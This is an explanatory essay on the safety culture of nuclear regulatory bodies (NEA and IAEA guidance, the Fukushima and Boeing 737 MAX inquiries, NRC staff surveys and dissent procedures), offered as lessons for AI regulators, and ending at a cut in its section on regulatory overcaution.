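# The safety culture of the regulatory body and its lessons for AI regulators

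## Why would a safety regulator need a safety culture of its own?

A safety regulator is a public authority that oversees a dangerous industry for people who cannot check it themselves. In nuclear power it is usually called the regulatory body. It sets safety rules, issues licences, inspects plants and takes action against companies that break the rules. The licensee is the company that holds the licence and runs the plant. Safety culture is, roughly, the attitudes and habits that lead people in an organisation to give safety the attention it needs. For about twenty-five years, nuclear experts worried mainly about the licensee's safety culture. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011, they began to worry about the regulator's as well. The same concern may apply to the bodies that governments have set up to test or regulate advanced AI systems.

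Nuclear agencies argue that a regulator's culture affects safety both through the regulator's own decisions and through its effect on the people who run the plant. These are the only ways it can affect safety, given how nuclear regulation divides responsibility. Regulators don't run reactors, and under the long-standing principle of prime responsibility for safety, the operator, not the regulator, answers first for the safety of what it runs. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), the OECD body through which the main nuclear countries cooperate, repeats this principle in its guidance. NEA's *The Characteristics of an Effective Nuclear Regulator* (2014), a booklet by a group of senior regulators, lists fourteen things a regulator must do, from writing rules to sponsoring research, and the stated purpose of all fourteen is that licensees properly meet their own responsibility.

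### From Chernobyl to the regulator

The phrase "safety culture" comes from a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The phrase spread quickly, but people didn't agree on what it meant, and INSAG tried to settle the meaning in its fourth report, INSAG-4, published by the IAEA as *Safety Culture* (1991). *Safety Culture* defines the term as the assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals that gives nuclear plant safety issues, as an overriding priority, the attention their significance warrants. This is still the standard definition, with small changes of wording.

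The definition covers structure as well as attitude, so a company with earnest staff but nobody clearly in charge of safety would not meet it. Neither would an organisation that treats every minor defect as an emergency, because attention must match significance. INSAG expected most organisations to respond "But this is what we do already", so it added concrete signs to look for and questions for self-examination.

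The idea that a regulator needs a safety culture of its own predates the 2011 Fukushima accident. INSAG-4 deals mostly with operators, and the NEA has described it as a text for operators whose concepts apply equally well to regulators. But it also addresses regulators directly. It says that an effective safety culture pervades the regulator's own organisation and staff, and it includes separate questions for governments and their agencies. In 1992, INSAG traced Chernobyl to a deficient safety culture that extended to the Soviet regulatory organisations. Work on regulators' own safety culture increased after Fukushima. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Safety Culture Self-Assessment for the Regulatory Body* (2019) acknowledges that most of the earlier work focused on licensees, and that before the accident not all regulators had begun to question their own behaviour or its influence on the companies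 they oversaw.

The NEA's 2014 booklet included safety culture in one of its four principles for an effective regulator; the others were independence, competence and openness. In June 2015, about 100 people, including several heads of national regulators, met in Paris to discuss the subject, and the proceedings were published in NEA's *Challenges and Enhancements to the Safety Culture of the Regulatory Body* (2015). A second booklet, NEA's *The Safety Culture of an Effective Nuclear Regulatory Body* (2016), set out five principles specifically for the regulator's culture. The IAEA's 2019 guidelines then gave regulators a method for assessing themselves.

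### How a regulator's habits could affect safety

The law leaves regulators a good deal of discretion, as INSAG noted in 1991. Staff have to choose which plant to inspect more closely, which finding to pursue, and whether a worrying new study justifies an expensive modification. Rules settle only part of this, so staff fall back on what their organisation treats as normal. The psychologist Edgar Schein, whose model of culture the IAEA uses, called the deepest layer of a culture its "basic assumptions". These form when a way of behaving works and people repeat it and teach it to newcomers, until nobody talks about it any more and staff may be unable to explain the reason for it.

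Such assumptions can favour safety or harm it. If officials assume that a severe accident cannot happen here, they will see a warning of one as unimportant, and dismissing it will be reasonable by the standards of their office. Independence and technical skill may not correct this, since an independent and expert regulator can share the industry's assumptions. This is a reason to examine the regulator's culture directly.

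The IAEA adds that regulators are supposed to oversee the safety culture of licensees, and staff who have never examined their own culture are poorly placed to question anyone else's. In the agency's experience, many senior managers at regulators accept that culture matters in general but feel uncomfortable with the details and go back to technical topics.

A regulator's safety culture also affects its licensees, though less directly. Because a regulator can refuse a licence or order costly work, its questions influence where a licensee's engineers spend their time. If it asks about trivia, they spend less time on the larger risks. If it dictates every detail, the licensee learns to do only what the regulator demands, and the licensee's staff, who know the plant better than any inspector does, have less reason to look for problems themselves. The NEA concluded in 2016 that a regulator "profoundly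 impacts" the licensee's safety culture and sense of responsibility through the regulator's strategy, daily oversight, relationships and the importance it gives to safety. On this view, a badly behaved regulator can erode the licensee's prime responsibility for safety. Participants at the 2015 workshop asked whether a regulator could become so strong and overbearing that operators stopped making their own decisions, and agreed that a healthy regulatory culture should prevent this.

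For some time, there was little data to support this argument. *The Mutual Impact of Nuclear Regulatory Bodies and License Holders* (NEA, 2024) reviewed 24 items of literature and found no large published study of how a nuclear regulator influences a licensee's safety culture, and very little on influence in the other direction. So the NEA working group, whose members are nuclear regulators, interviewed 60 people in 13 countries during 2022. It held 49 interviews, 22 at regulatory bodies and 27 at licensees (eleven of them in Japan). The interviewees were directors, managers, inspectors and safety culture specialists with long experience of dealing with the other side. Each interview lasted between an hour and a half and two hours, and the interviewers then sorted the responses by theme.

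In one case in the report, work to clear up old hazards at a fuel cycle facility had slowed, partly because the regulator's approach was too bureaucratic and conservative. The regulator brought senior people from the interested parties together to agree on a common safety goal, removed procedures it judged unnecessary, gave the licensee ownership of the risk, and encouraged new solutions that were fit for purpose. Hazard reduction began at several facilities and sped up significantly at others.

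Event statistics are another example. Licensees must notify the regulator of certain events so that everyone can learn from them. When a regulator concentrates on the number of events, it gives licensees a motive to report fewer. One interviewee said that the counting sometimes leads licensees to take counterproductive measures to avoid a reportable event.

These examples are good illustrations but fairly weak proof. Nobody compared the clean-up site with a similar one under the old approach. The regulator changed its strategy and procedures there, and we can only guess whether a change in its culture came first. The NEA also found no significant difference between what regulators and licensees told it, or between countries, and thinks the nuclear sector's strong international networks may be part of the reason. That is a little worrying, since sixty senior people who know the same professional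 world may agree because they have all learnt the same way of talking about it, rather than because they are right.

Licensees also influence regulators. According to the NEA, a licensee can impose unreasonable deadlines, dwell on its finances, or threaten to complain to the government that the regulator is holding back business. It can also be so competent that inspectors stop asking hard questions. The extreme case is regulatory capture, in which the companies a regulator oversees have undue influence over its decisions. Capture can happen without bribery. Inspectors need time to build working relationships before they become effective, but one who stays too long in a post may begin to lose objectivity.

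This conflicts somewhat with the NEA's own advice, which recommends a cooperative relationship with plenty of informal contact and mutual trust. The agency acknowledges the problem, citing a 2014 review by Black of cases in which regulators who sought cooperation were slow to act, and in one instance "simply too trusting". It advises regulators to give more latitude to licensees with a mature safety culture and stricter instructions to the rest. But the regulator has to judge which licensees are mature, and a captured regulator is most likely to judge wrongly.

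### Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX

The strongest evidence that regulators' cultures can fail comes from official inquiries. After the Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament appointed a ten-member commission, which held 900 hours of hearings. The commission concluded in its 2012 report, which the NEA quotes, that the regulators lacked a culture that "prioritised public safety over their own institutional wellbeing". According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission judged that the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, amounted to regulatory capture.

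Scientific American reported the commission's finding that the regulators knew structural reinforcement was necessary to meet new guidelines but, instead of demanding it, said the operator should act autonomously. In effect, the regulators used the operator's prime responsibility for safety as an excuse for not doing their own duty. William Magwood, the NEA's director-general, said at the 2015 workshop that the regulator had let the plant run without modification although several experts had raised the possibility of extreme tsunamis.

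Other reviewers put more weight on shared belief and on organisation. In slides on the NEA's work, the OECD listed three weaknesses in Japanese regulation: regulators did not challenge a widespread assumption that nuclear plants were safe, the regulatory structure was fragmented, and the inspection programme was rigid. The NEA cites the IAEA's 2015 report on the accident for the lesson that regulators with related duties need to coordinate, and for the view that safety analysts have to look at the interactions among everyone involved, including the regulator.

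The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, the transport committee of the House of Representatives investigated. Its 2020 report, as quoted by the NEA, describes the FAA's "waning safety culture" as a significant barrier to learning from the crashes. The committee also drew on a survey of the FAA's safety culture, which traced the core problem to how senior leaders responded to pressure from industry. According to the OECD slides, the FAA delegated too much of the certification work to Boeing, and its senior managers acted against the safety recommendations of their own technical experts.

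The two regulators failed in different ways. In Japan, a large part of the problem was that the regulators did not question a comfortable belief. At the FAA, technical staff saw reasons for concern, but managers overruled them. A programme that taught everyone to question assumptions might have helped NISA but done little for the FAA, where staff already asked plenty of questions and the problem was how managers acted on the answers.

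### How much can an accident prove?

An inquiry into a disaster can show in convincing detail how a culture contributed to it, but not how often regulators with similar habits oversee industries in which nothing terrible happens, because uneventful periods do not get the same scrutiny. Severe nuclear accidents are rare, so a complacent regulator might go a generation without one. Investigators also know which of the many warnings turned out to be true, unlike the officials who received them.

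Four commissions investigated Fukushima, each set up by people who expected the others to be biased. They mostly agreed that regulatory oversight had been weak and that a culture of safety was absent, though TEPCO's own report differed on some points. The broad agreement among the commissions makes the description of NISA more credible, but it doesn't show how common such regulators are, since all four studied the same accident.

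Factors other than the regulator's culture may also explain these failures. Japan had entrusted the regulation of nuclear power to the same bureaucracy that promoted it, so an official who pressed hard for expensive reinforcement would have been working against his own institution. The same officials might have behaved differently in a separate agency with a clear mandate. The FAA's delegation of certification to Boeing is likewise a formal arrangement, which a legislature can tighten without addressing culture. According to Scientific American, the chairman of the Diet's commission, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, used an introductory note to its report to blame characteristics of Japanese culture such as "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. If he was right, reforming the culture of one agency would achieve little. But an American regulator also grew too close to the company it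 oversaw, so national character is unlikely to be the full explanation.

Structure is harder to set aside, partly because it is hard to separate from culture. On Schein's account, people keep the assumptions that have worked for them, and an agency's structure does much to determine what works. A regulator inside a ministry that promotes nuclear power will tend to acquire assumptions that suit the ministry. Bad structure would then do its damage through culture, and it would make sense to fix the structure first. The best evidence that culture has some effect of its own is probably the FAA case, in which senior managers overruled the agency's experts. The delegation rules did not require them to reject the experts' advice, and the agency could have accepted it without any change in its legal powers. But this is one case, and managers under that much pressure from industry might have given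 way even in an agency with a much better culture.

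## What do the nuclear agencies ask of a regulator?

The NEA's 2016 booklet contains five principles for a regulator's safety culture, with 21 narrower "attributes" under them. Officials from fourteen countries wrote it, drawing on their own discussions, the 2015 workshop and earlier guidance. They didn't compare good regulators with bad ones to see which habits made the difference, so the principles are best read as advice from experienced practitioners. The NEA regards each attribute as necessary but not sufficient. It applies the attributes to both the regulator and the technical support organisations that advise it.

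### The five principles

The first principle is leadership for safety at all levels. Leaders must put safety first in ordinary decisions, particularly when it conflicts with a schedule or a budget. If leaders are unclear about what matters, staff receive competing messages and have to decide for themselves which to follow. Leaders should also make sure that the regulator has enough money, people and technical independence, and define each person's responsibilities clearly enough that no task is left unassigned.

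The NEA accepts that leaders will sometimes overrule their staff, but says they should take full accountability and explain why. Under this rule, the FAA's managers could still have rejected their experts' advice, but they would have had to give reasons, and a bad reason is harder to defend once the experts have heard it. Leaders also may not punish people for reporting their own or others' mistakes.

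The second principle makes all staff individually accountable for safety. They should take responsibility for their decisions, check one another's work and, where necessary, show "moral courage", by which the NEA means making the right decision even if it brings them into conflict with a licensee or another interested party. The NEA treats courage as something an organisation can develop, through expertise, a supportive environment and encouragement from leaders and colleagues. This seems sensible, because an inspector who understands the technical issue and knows that her manager will back her needs much less courage than one who is unsure of both.

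The third principle covers cooperation and open communication. Staff with specialised knowledge have to share it, or their colleagues may unknowingly dismiss an important safety issue. The regulator also needs formal ways for staff to disagree with its decisions, such as the dissent procedures used in the United States. It should resolve every concern and tell the person who raised it what happened. The IAEA gives "I'm reluctant to raise concerns because nothing ever happens" as a typical comment that an assessment might turn up. Staff could say this even of a regulator that deals with every concern, if it never reports back to them.

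Under the fourth principle, a regulator should take a systematic and holistic approach. It should check compliance with technical standards, but also look at the whole system that keeps a plant safe, including the economic and political pressures on the licensee. It should intervene in proportion to the risk, which nuclear regulators call a "graded approach". It should also write clear rules that aren't so detailed that they restrict the licensee too much, and make clear that following them isn't enough to fulfil the licensee's responsibility.

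The fifth principle is continuous learning. Regulators should assess their own culture periodically, invite peer reviews, and teach new staff the history of the regulator's decisions. The NEA also wants them to have access to an expert in safety culture, and suggests that they exchange lessons with regulators in other industries.

### Challenges and conflicting duties

The booklet also describes five challenges that can weaken a regulator's culture. The first is keeping the focus on safety. The NEA warns against the belief that a severe accident cannot happen, and against bureaucratic inertia, in which officials play down a problem to avoid dealing with it. It also describes a fear that new requirements will alarm the public by suggesting that the existing ones are inadequate, which gives even a conscientious official a reason to leave a weak rule in place.

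The second is outside pressure, which can come from governments, campaigners and local communities as well as from industry. The regulator must still treat each issue according to its significance. A regulator that gives in to a campaign about a minor hazard has less time for major ones.

The third challenge is building a regulatory system and adapting it. A country starting a nuclear programme has to create a regulator, often with contract staff from several countries and no institutional memory. Established regulators have to adapt as plants age and close or as national energy policy changes. The fourth challenge is maintaining competence while experienced people retire, budgets shrink and new technologies require new skills.

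The last challenge is emergencies. The NEA warns that a regulator's safety culture may undergo a kind of "regression" in an emergency, as staff lose their usual points of reference. It therefore recommends a special team with the means, skills and leadership to respond.

Some of the duties in the booklet conflict, most clearly over openness. A regulator should explain its decisions to the public, but it also needs complete information from licensees, who may be less forthcoming if they know it might have to publish what they say. The NEA acknowledges the problem but gives little guidance beyond telling regulators to find "appropriate ways" to keep the dialogue open. Promising confidentiality would encourage licensees to talk but make it harder for outsiders to check the regulator's work. A regulator can legally compel a licensee to hand over documents, but probably not to volunteer its doubts.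 Security makes openness harder still, because some information about a plant would be useful to an attacker.

The other conflict is between firm oversight and the operator's prime responsibility for safety. The NEA wants regulators to scrutinise operations constantly without interfering unduly in the licensee's processes or taking over its safety decisions. A regulator can often do both. If it finds a cooling system unreliable, it can state how reliable the system must be, refuse permission to run the plant until the system meets that standard, and leave the choice of repair to the licensee. But a weak licensee may not be able to choose well, and then the regulator must either take over part of the job or keep the plant shut. Before Fukushima, Japan's regulators presented their neglect as restraint, and the NEA gives no test for telling neglect from proper restraint.

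### How a regulator assesses itself

The IAEA's 2019 guidelines contain a procedure for the kind of self-assessment that the fifth principle calls for. They start from Schein's model, which divides an organisation's culture into three levels. The top level consists of "artefacts", the things a visitor can see, such as documents, logos, mission statements and furniture. The middle level is the values that members profess. The bottom level is their basic assumptions, which do most to determine how people behave. Trainers often draw the model as an iceberg with only the artefacts above the water.

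Assessors cannot infer the assumptions from the artefacts alone. A "safety first" poster may hang in an office whether or not anyone there believes it. Assessors therefore need several kinds of evidence, including long conversations with staff.

The assessment team typically has 8 to 12 people from different departments and ranks, including administrative staff. Ideally, at least one has a background in behavioural science. A senior manager acts as sponsor. The IAEA strongly recommends including an outside expert as well, since a team of insiders may share the blind spots it is looking for. For a first assessment, the IAEA offers a three-day workshop for senior managers and two five-day courses for the team.

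The team collects data in five ways:

- A questionnaire puts the same questions to all staff and takes each of them about an hour. It mostly measures the safety climate, meaning how staff perceive their working environment at that moment. It also provides a baseline for later years.
- In a document review, team members read inspection reports, licensing decisions and internal notes for signs of how the regulator reasons. They aren't auditing the documents for errors.
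- Observers sit in on meetings where staff make safety decisions, and watch how people handle conflict when someone senior is present. Observing inspections is harder, because it may distract the inspectors or make them feel that someone is grading them.
- Interviews last an hour or two, with one team member asking questions and another taking notes. The interviewer starts with an open question and narrows it down to concrete examples.
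- Focus groups of 8 to 12 people talk for about two hours with little interference. The IAEA wants at least one group of senior managers, one of front-line staff and one of mixed rank, since the differences between them help to reveal who holds power and what people will say in front of whom.

The IAEA considers interviews and focus groups the most effective ways to reach the deeper levels of culture, but they take a lot of staff time. Its sample plan has 30 interviews, 10 focus groups, 50 observations and 50 documents, and takes ten team members forty working days each. The Swiss nuclear regulator, which had 150 employees, used similar methods in an assessment it completed in 2014. It spent about 8,000 person-hours, more than a working week per employee. The work took three years, which the project team later thought was too long.

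The analysis has two stages. In the descriptive analysis, the team takes each of the five methods separately, breaks the data into individual comments, stories and events, groups them into themes, and asks what people must be taking for granted for all this to make sense to them. It then looks for recurring themes and contradictions across the methods. The team tries not to judge at this stage, because if it started from a list of virtues, it would tend to find whatever was on the list.

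The judging comes in the normative analysis. The team compares its themes with five characteristics of a good safety culture, which the IAEA takes from an older safety guide:

- people openly recognise safety as a value
- leaders give clear direction on safety
- everyone knows who answers for safety
- safety is part of all the organisation's work
- the organisation keeps learning how to be safer

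A theme that contradicts one of these is an area for improvement, and a theme that agrees with one may be a strength worth protecting. Themes that do neither stay in the description of the culture. The team then drafts a report and an action plan that limits how many changes the regulator attempts at once.

### An invented example

Suppose a regulator with 200 staff carries out such an assessment. The regulator, figures and comments in this example are invented.

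In the questionnaire, 85% of staff agree that safety comes before deadlines. But only 40% say they would ask for more time if they found a new problem in the last week of a licence review. In interviews, several reviewers say that managers ring them about late reviews and never about superficial ones. One says he "parks" late questions in a follow-up letter, which goes to the licensee after the licence is issued. The document review finds twelve such letters from the past two years, seven of them still unanswered. Observers notice that meetings about licences usually begin with the schedule.

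The theme is that staff put off questions that arise late until after the decision. The team then infers what staff must believe for this to seem reasonable. Its best guess is that they assume something like "a plant that has run safely until now can wait a few more months for an answer". This assumption wouldn't appear in a mission statement, and many of the staff would deny believing it.

A shortage of reviewers at the regulator may be part of the problem, but it can't be all of it. When the team looks at a department with time to spare, it finds that reviewers there set questions aside too.

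In the normative analysis, the team finds that the assumption conflicts with recognising safety as a value, because in practice the deadline takes priority. Accountability is also weak, because nobody is responsible for a deferred question once the licence is issued. The action plan lets any reviewer pause a review over an open safety question. A manager who wants to go ahead anyway must sign a written explanation and name someone to answer the question by a fixed date.

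A year later, the team counts the pauses and unanswered letters, and interviews the reviewers again. If nobody has used the pause, there may have been no late questions, or reviewers may still expect trouble for delaying a licence. The team can't tell which from the count alone, but might be able to from the interviews.

### Where an assessment can mislead

Inferring an assumption from the evidence is the weakest part of the method. The team in the example could check its guess against a rival explanation, but a real team will often have several plausible assumptions and no quiet department for comparison. The NEA acknowledged in 2016 that assessment methods and performance indicators for regulators' safety culture needed more work.

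The IAEA allows small regulators to use fewer methods, but warns that this may give a limited picture of the culture and lead to wrong conclusions. For example, if the invented regulator had tried to save money by running only the survey, with a single question about deadlines, it would have learnt that 85% of its staff put safety first. The IAEA advises small regulators to consult an expert before dropping any method.

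It also suggests that regulators look at their recent performance, staff feedback and outside reviews to judge whether a reduced assessment would be enough, on the grounds that performance is a direct product of culture. This argument is risky because accidents are so rare that good performance figures may owe a lot to luck. A complacent regulator would take them as proof that it didn't need to look deeper.

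Another weakness is that senior managers approve the draft report, and may change the proposed action plan, before the rest of the staff see the results. The IAEA has good reason to involve them, since an assessment without their support will probably achieve nothing. But if the main problem is how managers treat their experts, as it was at the FAA, the managers have the most to lose from the findings and get to edit them first. The IAEA's safety standard on leadership and management also calls for an independent assessment, which should help if the assessors are in fact independent.

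The IAEA has been revising some of the guidance around the method. The August 2025 draft of its new safety guide, *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2025), applies to regulators as well as operators. It recommends using several complementary assessment methods and data from all levels and functions of the organisation. In a provision that bears directly on the invented example, it also recommends that senior managers make sure performance indicators don't discourage the behaviour that safety requires.

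The draft includes a new framework of traits and attributes for a strong safety culture, developed in an effort to merge competing models. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*, nuclear organisations had struggled to comply with several sets of guidelines that had similar aims but different structures. The new guide will replace one older guide but not the one that contains the five characteristics, so a regulator could soon have two official frameworks for judging its culture. In November 2025 the IAEA was still working through comments on the draft. In its replies, the IAEA (2025) rejected a proposal to put "safety culture" in the title because it now prefers the term "culture for safety".

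### What regulators say they do

The NEA's *Methods for Assessing and Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Regulatory Body* (2021) is the most detailed survey of regulators' own practice. In 2019 an NEA working group sent a questionnaire to regulators and received answers from 18 countries, including China. The group used the answers to compile 21 methods for training staff and raising awareness, and 32 for examining the regulator's own culture. It classed 13 of the 32 as self-reflection, in which staff try to understand how their organisation works, and the other 19 as self-assessment, in which they measure it against a standard.

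The methods vary. One regulator sends its future inspectors to spend a week or two with a licensee, where they might sit through a night shift in the control room of a nuclear plant. The licensee can refuse the visit, and the regulator promises not to use it for oversight. New inspectors from regional offices normally go to a site outside their own territory, which presumably reduces the risk that they will later be lenient with their hosts. Other regulators have used a board-game-style discussion called the "Serious Game", or workshops in which a team looks for a metaphor for the way it works. One interviewed licensees about their complaints, which led to, among other things, a course for inspectors on their own attitudes.

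Most of the self-assessments use a questionnaire, but some regulators that had relied on numbers alone told the NEA that they had come to value interviews and discussions. The working group recommends combining the two. It also advises beginners to start with something simple that will produce an early success, and says that getting started matters more than which method they use first. This advice is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's warnings about reduced assessments, unless the regulator treats the first exercise as practice and doesn't use it to judge whether its culture is healthy.

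The NEA asked regulators for methods they considered notable and effective, so the catalogue lists methods that practitioners like. The working group found that even regulators that tried to reach basic assumptions had difficulty doing so. It also found little information on how to measure whether the methods change the regulator or make its licensees safer. Few of the improvement methods involve licensees, although licensees deal with the regulator every week and might be the first to notice a change.

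## What is known about the safety culture of real regulators?

There is very little research on the safety culture of actual regulators. Reiman and Norros studied the Finnish nuclear regulator in 2002, and Bernard published a maturity matrix in 2018, a grid for grading how far an organisation's culture has developed. A study of one regulator can't show whether regulators with better cultures have safer plants, and neither can a grid until someone checks what its grades predict. No published study seems to have linked a regulator's culture to safety at plants. The NEA couldn't find a large study even of how regulators influence their licensees' culture, let alone plant safety.

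It would be hard to study whether a regulator's safety culture affects the safety of the plants it oversees. Only about thirty countries run nuclear power plants, the plants differ in age and design, and severe accidents are too rare to support a comparison. Counts of smaller events depend on how willing licensees are to report them, so a regulator with a good culture might receive more reports than one with a poor culture.

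The most detailed public evidence comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its Inspector General, an independent watchdog within the agency, commissioned seven staff surveys between 1998 and 2020. They measure how staff see the regulator, not whether it does its job well.

### The 2020 staff survey

The consulting firm Willis Towers Watson ran the latest survey in February 2020 for the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2020). It first held 13 interviews and four focus groups to find out what to ask, then sent 80 questions to all 2,802 permanent employees. Of these, 2,132 (76%) answered, up from 70% in 2015. The firm grouped the questions into 13 categories and scored each category by the average share of favourable answers.

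Scores fell in all 12 categories that were comparable with 2015, nine of them by a statistically significant amount. The consultants had not seen such large declines in any earlier edition. The score for recruiting, developing and keeping good people fell by 18 points, and the scores for management and for the agency's objectives fell by 10 each. The share of favourable answers to the question of whether management's decisions are consistent with the agency's mission fell by 13 points.

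Safety was still among the highest-scoring categories, at 75% or more, but scores on five of its questions had fallen significantly since 2015. The largest declines since 2012 were in staff's confidence that managers properly resolve the safety issues reported to them, and in their belief that the culture makes it easy to raise concerns.

Senior and middle managers were at least 10 points more favourable than the agency as a whole in every category but one. Non-supervisors were below the average in every category, significantly so in two: the working environment, which includes raising concerns, and the formal procedures for differing views. Resident inspectors, who work at the plants, rated management more than 10 points below the agency average. The consultants point out that managers are happier than their staff in most organisations, so the gap isn't in itself a sign of a bad regulator.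 But it does mean a manager's impression is a poor guide to whether people feel free to disagree.

Focus group participants were also divided, with some thinking the NRC had a strong safety culture and others thinking it had none. Staff worried that a new initiative to concentrate reviews on the largest risks would reduce attention to safety. Most leaders thought the initiative was no riskier than the old approach and that nobody had explained it properly.

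### What the regression can and can't show

The consultants then looked for the categories that best predicted the safety score. They used multiple regression, which estimates how one variable changes with each of several others while holding the rest constant. Three categories together accounted for 73% of the variation in safety scores:

predicted safety score = constant + 0.38 × management + 0.29 × differing views + 0.28 × objectives

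Suppose two employees give the same answers about the dissent procedures and the agency's objectives, but one rates management a point higher. If all the scores are on the same scale, the model predicts she will rate safety about 0.38 points higher.

The consultants concluded that safety at the NRC is "highly affected by attitudes toward Management", but the regression can't establish this. Each person answered all the questions in one sitting, so someone who is generally fed up, perhaps about the budget, will tend to give low ratings on everything. The influence could also run the other way, since an employee who has seen managers mishandle a safety issue will think worse of management. The safety category also includes questions about how managers investigate and resolve safety issues, so it should correlate with opinions of management in any case.

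Even a causal link would only connect one set of opinions with another. By changing dissent procedures in some offices before others, the NRC could test whether better procedures make staff more confident about safety. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show whether greater confidence means better decisions.

The Inspector General doesn't appear to have repeated the survey since 2020, although earlier editions came every three to five years. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists two audit and evaluation reports on the NRC issued in the six months to March 2026, one on the agency's accounts and one on its main management challenges.

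Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, note that the NRC came 23rd out of 26 medium-sized agencies in a 2023 ranking based on a government-wide survey of federal employees, after holding first place from 2007 to 2010. This is consistent with the 2020 results, but the survey is mostly about working conditions, and an unhappy workforce can still be careful about safety.

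### How NRC staff record a disagreement

The NRC has two formal procedures for dissent, and it expects staff to talk to their supervisors before using either. Staff can file a non-concurrence while a document is still a draft, or a differing professional opinion once the agency has taken a position.

Before the NRC issues a document, the relevant staff and offices must sign off on it, or "concur". Under the NRC's (2020) directive on non-concurrence, an employee who disagrees can instead fill in a form explaining why. The employee's managers respond, and a senior manager above the person due to sign the document oversees the outcome. The form is attached to the draft, so the signatory sees the objection and can either sign the document or send it back for more work. If the document goes to the commissioners who head the agency, the form goes too. Managers must not hold the employee responsible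 for the delay, and they are supposed to adjust the schedule where possible.

In one paper on changes to reactor inspections, for instance, NRC staff told the commissioners that they had considered a non-concurrence about how to screen inspection findings. The commissioners therefore knew that at least one person who had worked on the proposal disagreed with part of it.

A differing professional opinion is more like an appeal. The steps below follow the directive that the NRC (2023) issued, with details of the panel from *Open Work Environment*, an older NRC description:

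1. An employee or contractor submits a form disputing an established technical, legal or policy position.
2. The programme's managers assign the case to the head of the responsible office or region, or a deputy, who will decide it.
3. A panel of three people who know the subject reviews the dispute. The employee chooses one of them.
4. The panel sends its conclusions to the decision-maker, who gives the employee a decision with reasons and sets dates for any follow-up.
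5. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal, usually to the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior staff official.

Until 2026, the agency aimed to finish the first decision within 135 business days and an appeal within 77.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes how the NRC handled a reactor with a heavily damaged emergency diesel generator. These generators power a reactor's safety systems if the plant loses outside electricity. The licence allowed the reactor to run for up to 10 days with one generator out of service, but the repair would take much longer. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, and the NRC agreed. One or more staff members then filed differing professional opinions against the approval.

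By that stage, the owner already had the permission the dissenters objected to. The final decision on their objection belonged to the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which licenses reactors. This arrangement is practical because the director understands the issue and can change the policy. But to uphold an objection, the director has to find fault with the work of his or her own office. The panel and the right of appeal are meant to compensate for this.

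Both directives forbid reprisals, but staff haven't always trusted the protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* quotes 2015 results in which only 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. Utility Dive reported that employees quoted in a leaked copy of the same study said the agency had passed them over for promotion for using the procedures.

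These reports are worrying, but they don't show how common retaliation is. Even the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticizes the NRC, warns that one set of figures about people who had filed differing opinions might be based on a single person's answers. The NRC says it revised both directives partly in response to the study.

### Faster dissent

In March 2026 the NRC cut the time limits for handling differing views, as Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reported. Non-concurrences had typically taken 59 business days, and the new target is 11 to 15. The target for differing professional opinions fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Staff now screen each case for safety significance and check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue. The people assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish it.

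Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many of the disputes were "not all that safety significant" and that the agency shouldn't spend years on unimportant ones. He said the reviews would be just as thorough. In two trials on non-concurrences, the new process took an average of 7.5 business days.

Some of this is clearly an improvement. A dissenter gains nothing when panel members' other jobs delay an answer for months, and a quick answer may arrive in time to affect the decision. But staff use the two procedures only about ten times a year, among thousands of decisions. Although dissent can badly delay a particular licence, it probably isn't a large part of the agency's workload.

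The screening is more of a concern, because safety significance is often what the two sides disagree about. If a reviewer thinks a fault is dangerous and her managers think it is minor, someone has to rate its significance before anyone has studied her argument in depth. A low rating then reduces the effort put into checking whether the rating was right. Two quick trials can't settle this. The NRC would need to compare the quality of its answers under the old and new systems, for example by asking outside engineers to review a sample without telling them which system produced each answer.

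### Should a safety regulator weigh the benefits?

The new time limits are part of a larger dispute over what the NRC is for. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 is meant to speed up the deployment of new reactors. According to the NRC's *Mission Alignment* (2025), the law required the agency to rewrite its mission statement to say that it would regulate efficiently and not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The agency's existing duty to provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection remained. The law also requires the NRC to keep any delay from a differing opinion in proportion to the opinion's safety significance.

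President Trump's Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, went further. It says that the NRC's mission includes "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". In licensing and regulating, the agency must consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security as well as safety, health and the environment. The order also required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months, set fixed deadlines for licensing, and reorganise and cut staff, though some functions, such as licensing new reactors, could grow.

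This is compatible with treating safety as an overriding priority if the NRC first decides how safe a reactor must be and then looks for the quickest way to check that it meets that standard. Nuclear power's benefits are then a reason to avoid waste. But if the agency accepts a lower standard because the country needs electricity, it is giving up some safety for those benefits. People may reasonably support some trades of this kind, but describing them as putting safety above everything else would be misleading.

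The NRC says safety remains its "North Star", and its *OEDO LEAD Framework Guide* (2026), on leadership and culture, repeats the phrase. The NRC's 2025 guidance also says that regulatory decisions must be free from outside influence. But the emphasis has changed. The NEA wants regulators to have the moral courage to withstand conflict, while the NRC now asks its staff to be "courageous and bold", meaning that they should champion innovation and welcome new ideas. A regulator could use both kinds of courage, but they will sometimes call for different actions from an inspector who has a doubt about a new design.

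### The case that the NRC is too cautious

One objection to any safety-first culture is that it tends to become too cautious. People blame a regulator for an accident it failed to prevent, but rarely for a reactor that nobody built. Officials therefore have a reason to ask one more question, even when the answer is unlikely to matter. Other people then pay more for electricity or breathe the smoke from whatever plant runs instead.

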